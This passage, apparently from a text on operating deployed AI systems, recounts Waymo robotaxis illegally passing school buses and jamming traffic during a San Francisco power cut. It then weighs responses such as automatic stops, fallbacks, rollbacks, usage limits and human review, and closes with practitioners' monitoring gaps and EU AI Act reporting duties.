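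Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, but the company only later recognised it as the start of a pattern. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The Austin school district did not know that cameras on its buses had also recorded violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that bus drivers had told the district nothing. District police reviewed the footage and found the violations only after a similar case in Atlanta led to a federal inquiry.

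The failure was easy to miss in overall driving statistics. When NHTSA (2025) opened that inquiry in October, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Based on that mileage and its contact with Waymo about the Atlanta case, NHTSA thought earlier cases were very likely. Waymo links 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. That is roughly one citation per million miles, so a monitor would have to count violations per encounter with a stopped school bus to show a clear change.

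Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Austin ISD's letter to the company of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one case, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. The school district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school.

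Waymo refused, saying that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, but the remedy was the update they already had. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports. That was five more in eight weeks, a lower rate than the earlier average of 1.5 a week, but those weeks included the winter holidays, so the numbers are too small to show a clear improvement.

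In one of the later cases, the immediate cause was instead a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Correcting the software's reasoning about blocked buses could not have prevented the Waymo car from passing, because it did so after the assistant's wrong answer.

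The district's assistant police chief told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". When all the cars in a fleet run the same software, a mistake recurs across the fleet until a successful update corrects it in every car. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had fully installed the remedy. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The first fix was not enough, and it is still unclear whether later changes have solved the problem.

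### Choosing a response

The right response depends on how much time is left and how much a false alarm costs. The speeds below are rough.

| Response | Speed | Main cost | When it does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Under a second | False alarms interrupt good work | Stopping is itself dangerous |
| Fallback to a simpler system | Seconds | Worse service | The simpler system has the same weakness |
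| Limits on where or when the system runs | Hours | Some users lose the service | The failure also occurs within the limits |
| Rollback to an older version | Minutes to a day | Loss of recent improvements | The world has changed, and the older version fails too |
| Human review | Minutes to days | Staff time | Reviewers are overloaded or lack the evidence |

In the example of the 10,000 runs, an automatic stop would interrupt 495 healthy runs in order to stop 90 failures. If every stop comes in time, it is worthwhile when

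cost of a failure > 495/90 × cost of a needless interruption

or about 5.5 times. Stopping an unwanted bank transfer easily meets that condition, while stopping a slightly clumsy summary does not. An operator can also apply different responses to different actions, for example by pausing payments automatically and sending doubtful text to a reviewer.

A simpler system can take over when shutting off the AI system would leave nothing doing its job. The Volvo that Uber modified came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off during automated driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection, and Uber later made both features available again.

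Rollback works best when an update caused the failure. It would not have helped with the Michigan sepsis alerts, because an older version of the score would have been applied to the same feverish COVID-19 patients. Rollback can also be used within a single agent run. In one test, returning the agent to an earlier step and telling it which check had failed corrected 45% of wrong answers. However, this cannot undo outside actions, such as sending an email.

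Limiting how a system is used can prevent harm while engineers look for the cause of a fault. In 2026, Waymo found that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. The company restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes (NHTSA, 2026). It was still developing the remedy in June, when the regulator acknowledged the recall of 3,871 vehicles, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). The Austin school district had asked for this kind of restriction but did not get it. Such a restriction means fewer rides, but it prevents harm even if the first repair fails.

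### When stopping is dangerous

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to continue. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, quotes Waymo as writing that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a sudden rise in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers. Waiting cars blocked traffic, and some blocked each other.

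Each car did something that would have been cautious on its own, but one outside event triggered the same request across the fleet. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. If 50 requests arrive each minute, 300 are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car in line waits 15 minutes. A team large enough for an ordinary day can therefore be too small when many cars need help at once.

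Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. It also planned an update to let them cross such junctions more decisively, which would reduce requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could be a serious obstacle after an earthquake or during a fire.

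Stopping software can also be unsafe, for similar reasons. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both copies incomplete, and a hospital that switches off a poorly performing sepsis score also loses the correct warnings it gave. Engineers need to define a safe state for each stage of a task in advance, such as "finish this transfer, then start no others", and test whether the system can reach that state when many alarms arrive together.

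### What practitioners say they lack

Many organisations could not carry out the steps within the time budget, even with a good monitor. For the NIST report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The report collects the difficulties these sources described, so it doesn't show how common each one is, but several directly affect how organisations act on an alarm.

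Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted agreed deviation thresholds that would trigger a review or a repair. Without these, staff have to argue about whether a change is a failure while the change continues. Participants also lacked good sets of correct answers to check a system against. They described logs scattered over many machines and services, which slows down reconstructing what happened. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

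Information also fails to reach the people who could use it. The company that builds a model may not know how its customers use it, and customers may not know what has changed in the model. Privacy law can prevent them from sharing activity logs, and companies have little incentive to publish their failures. Participants did not always know where to report a problem. Naveed and colleagues found in their review that tools have largely automated observation and detection, but people still do much of the investigation and response. They also found that no source they reviewed covers a whole production system, from incoming data to business results.

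In the European Union, the AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. Under Article 73, they must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. They have ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The reporting period begins only when the provider learns of the incident, which for a silent failure may be long after the harm. The Act's original text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems,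 so the starting date depends on that amendment.
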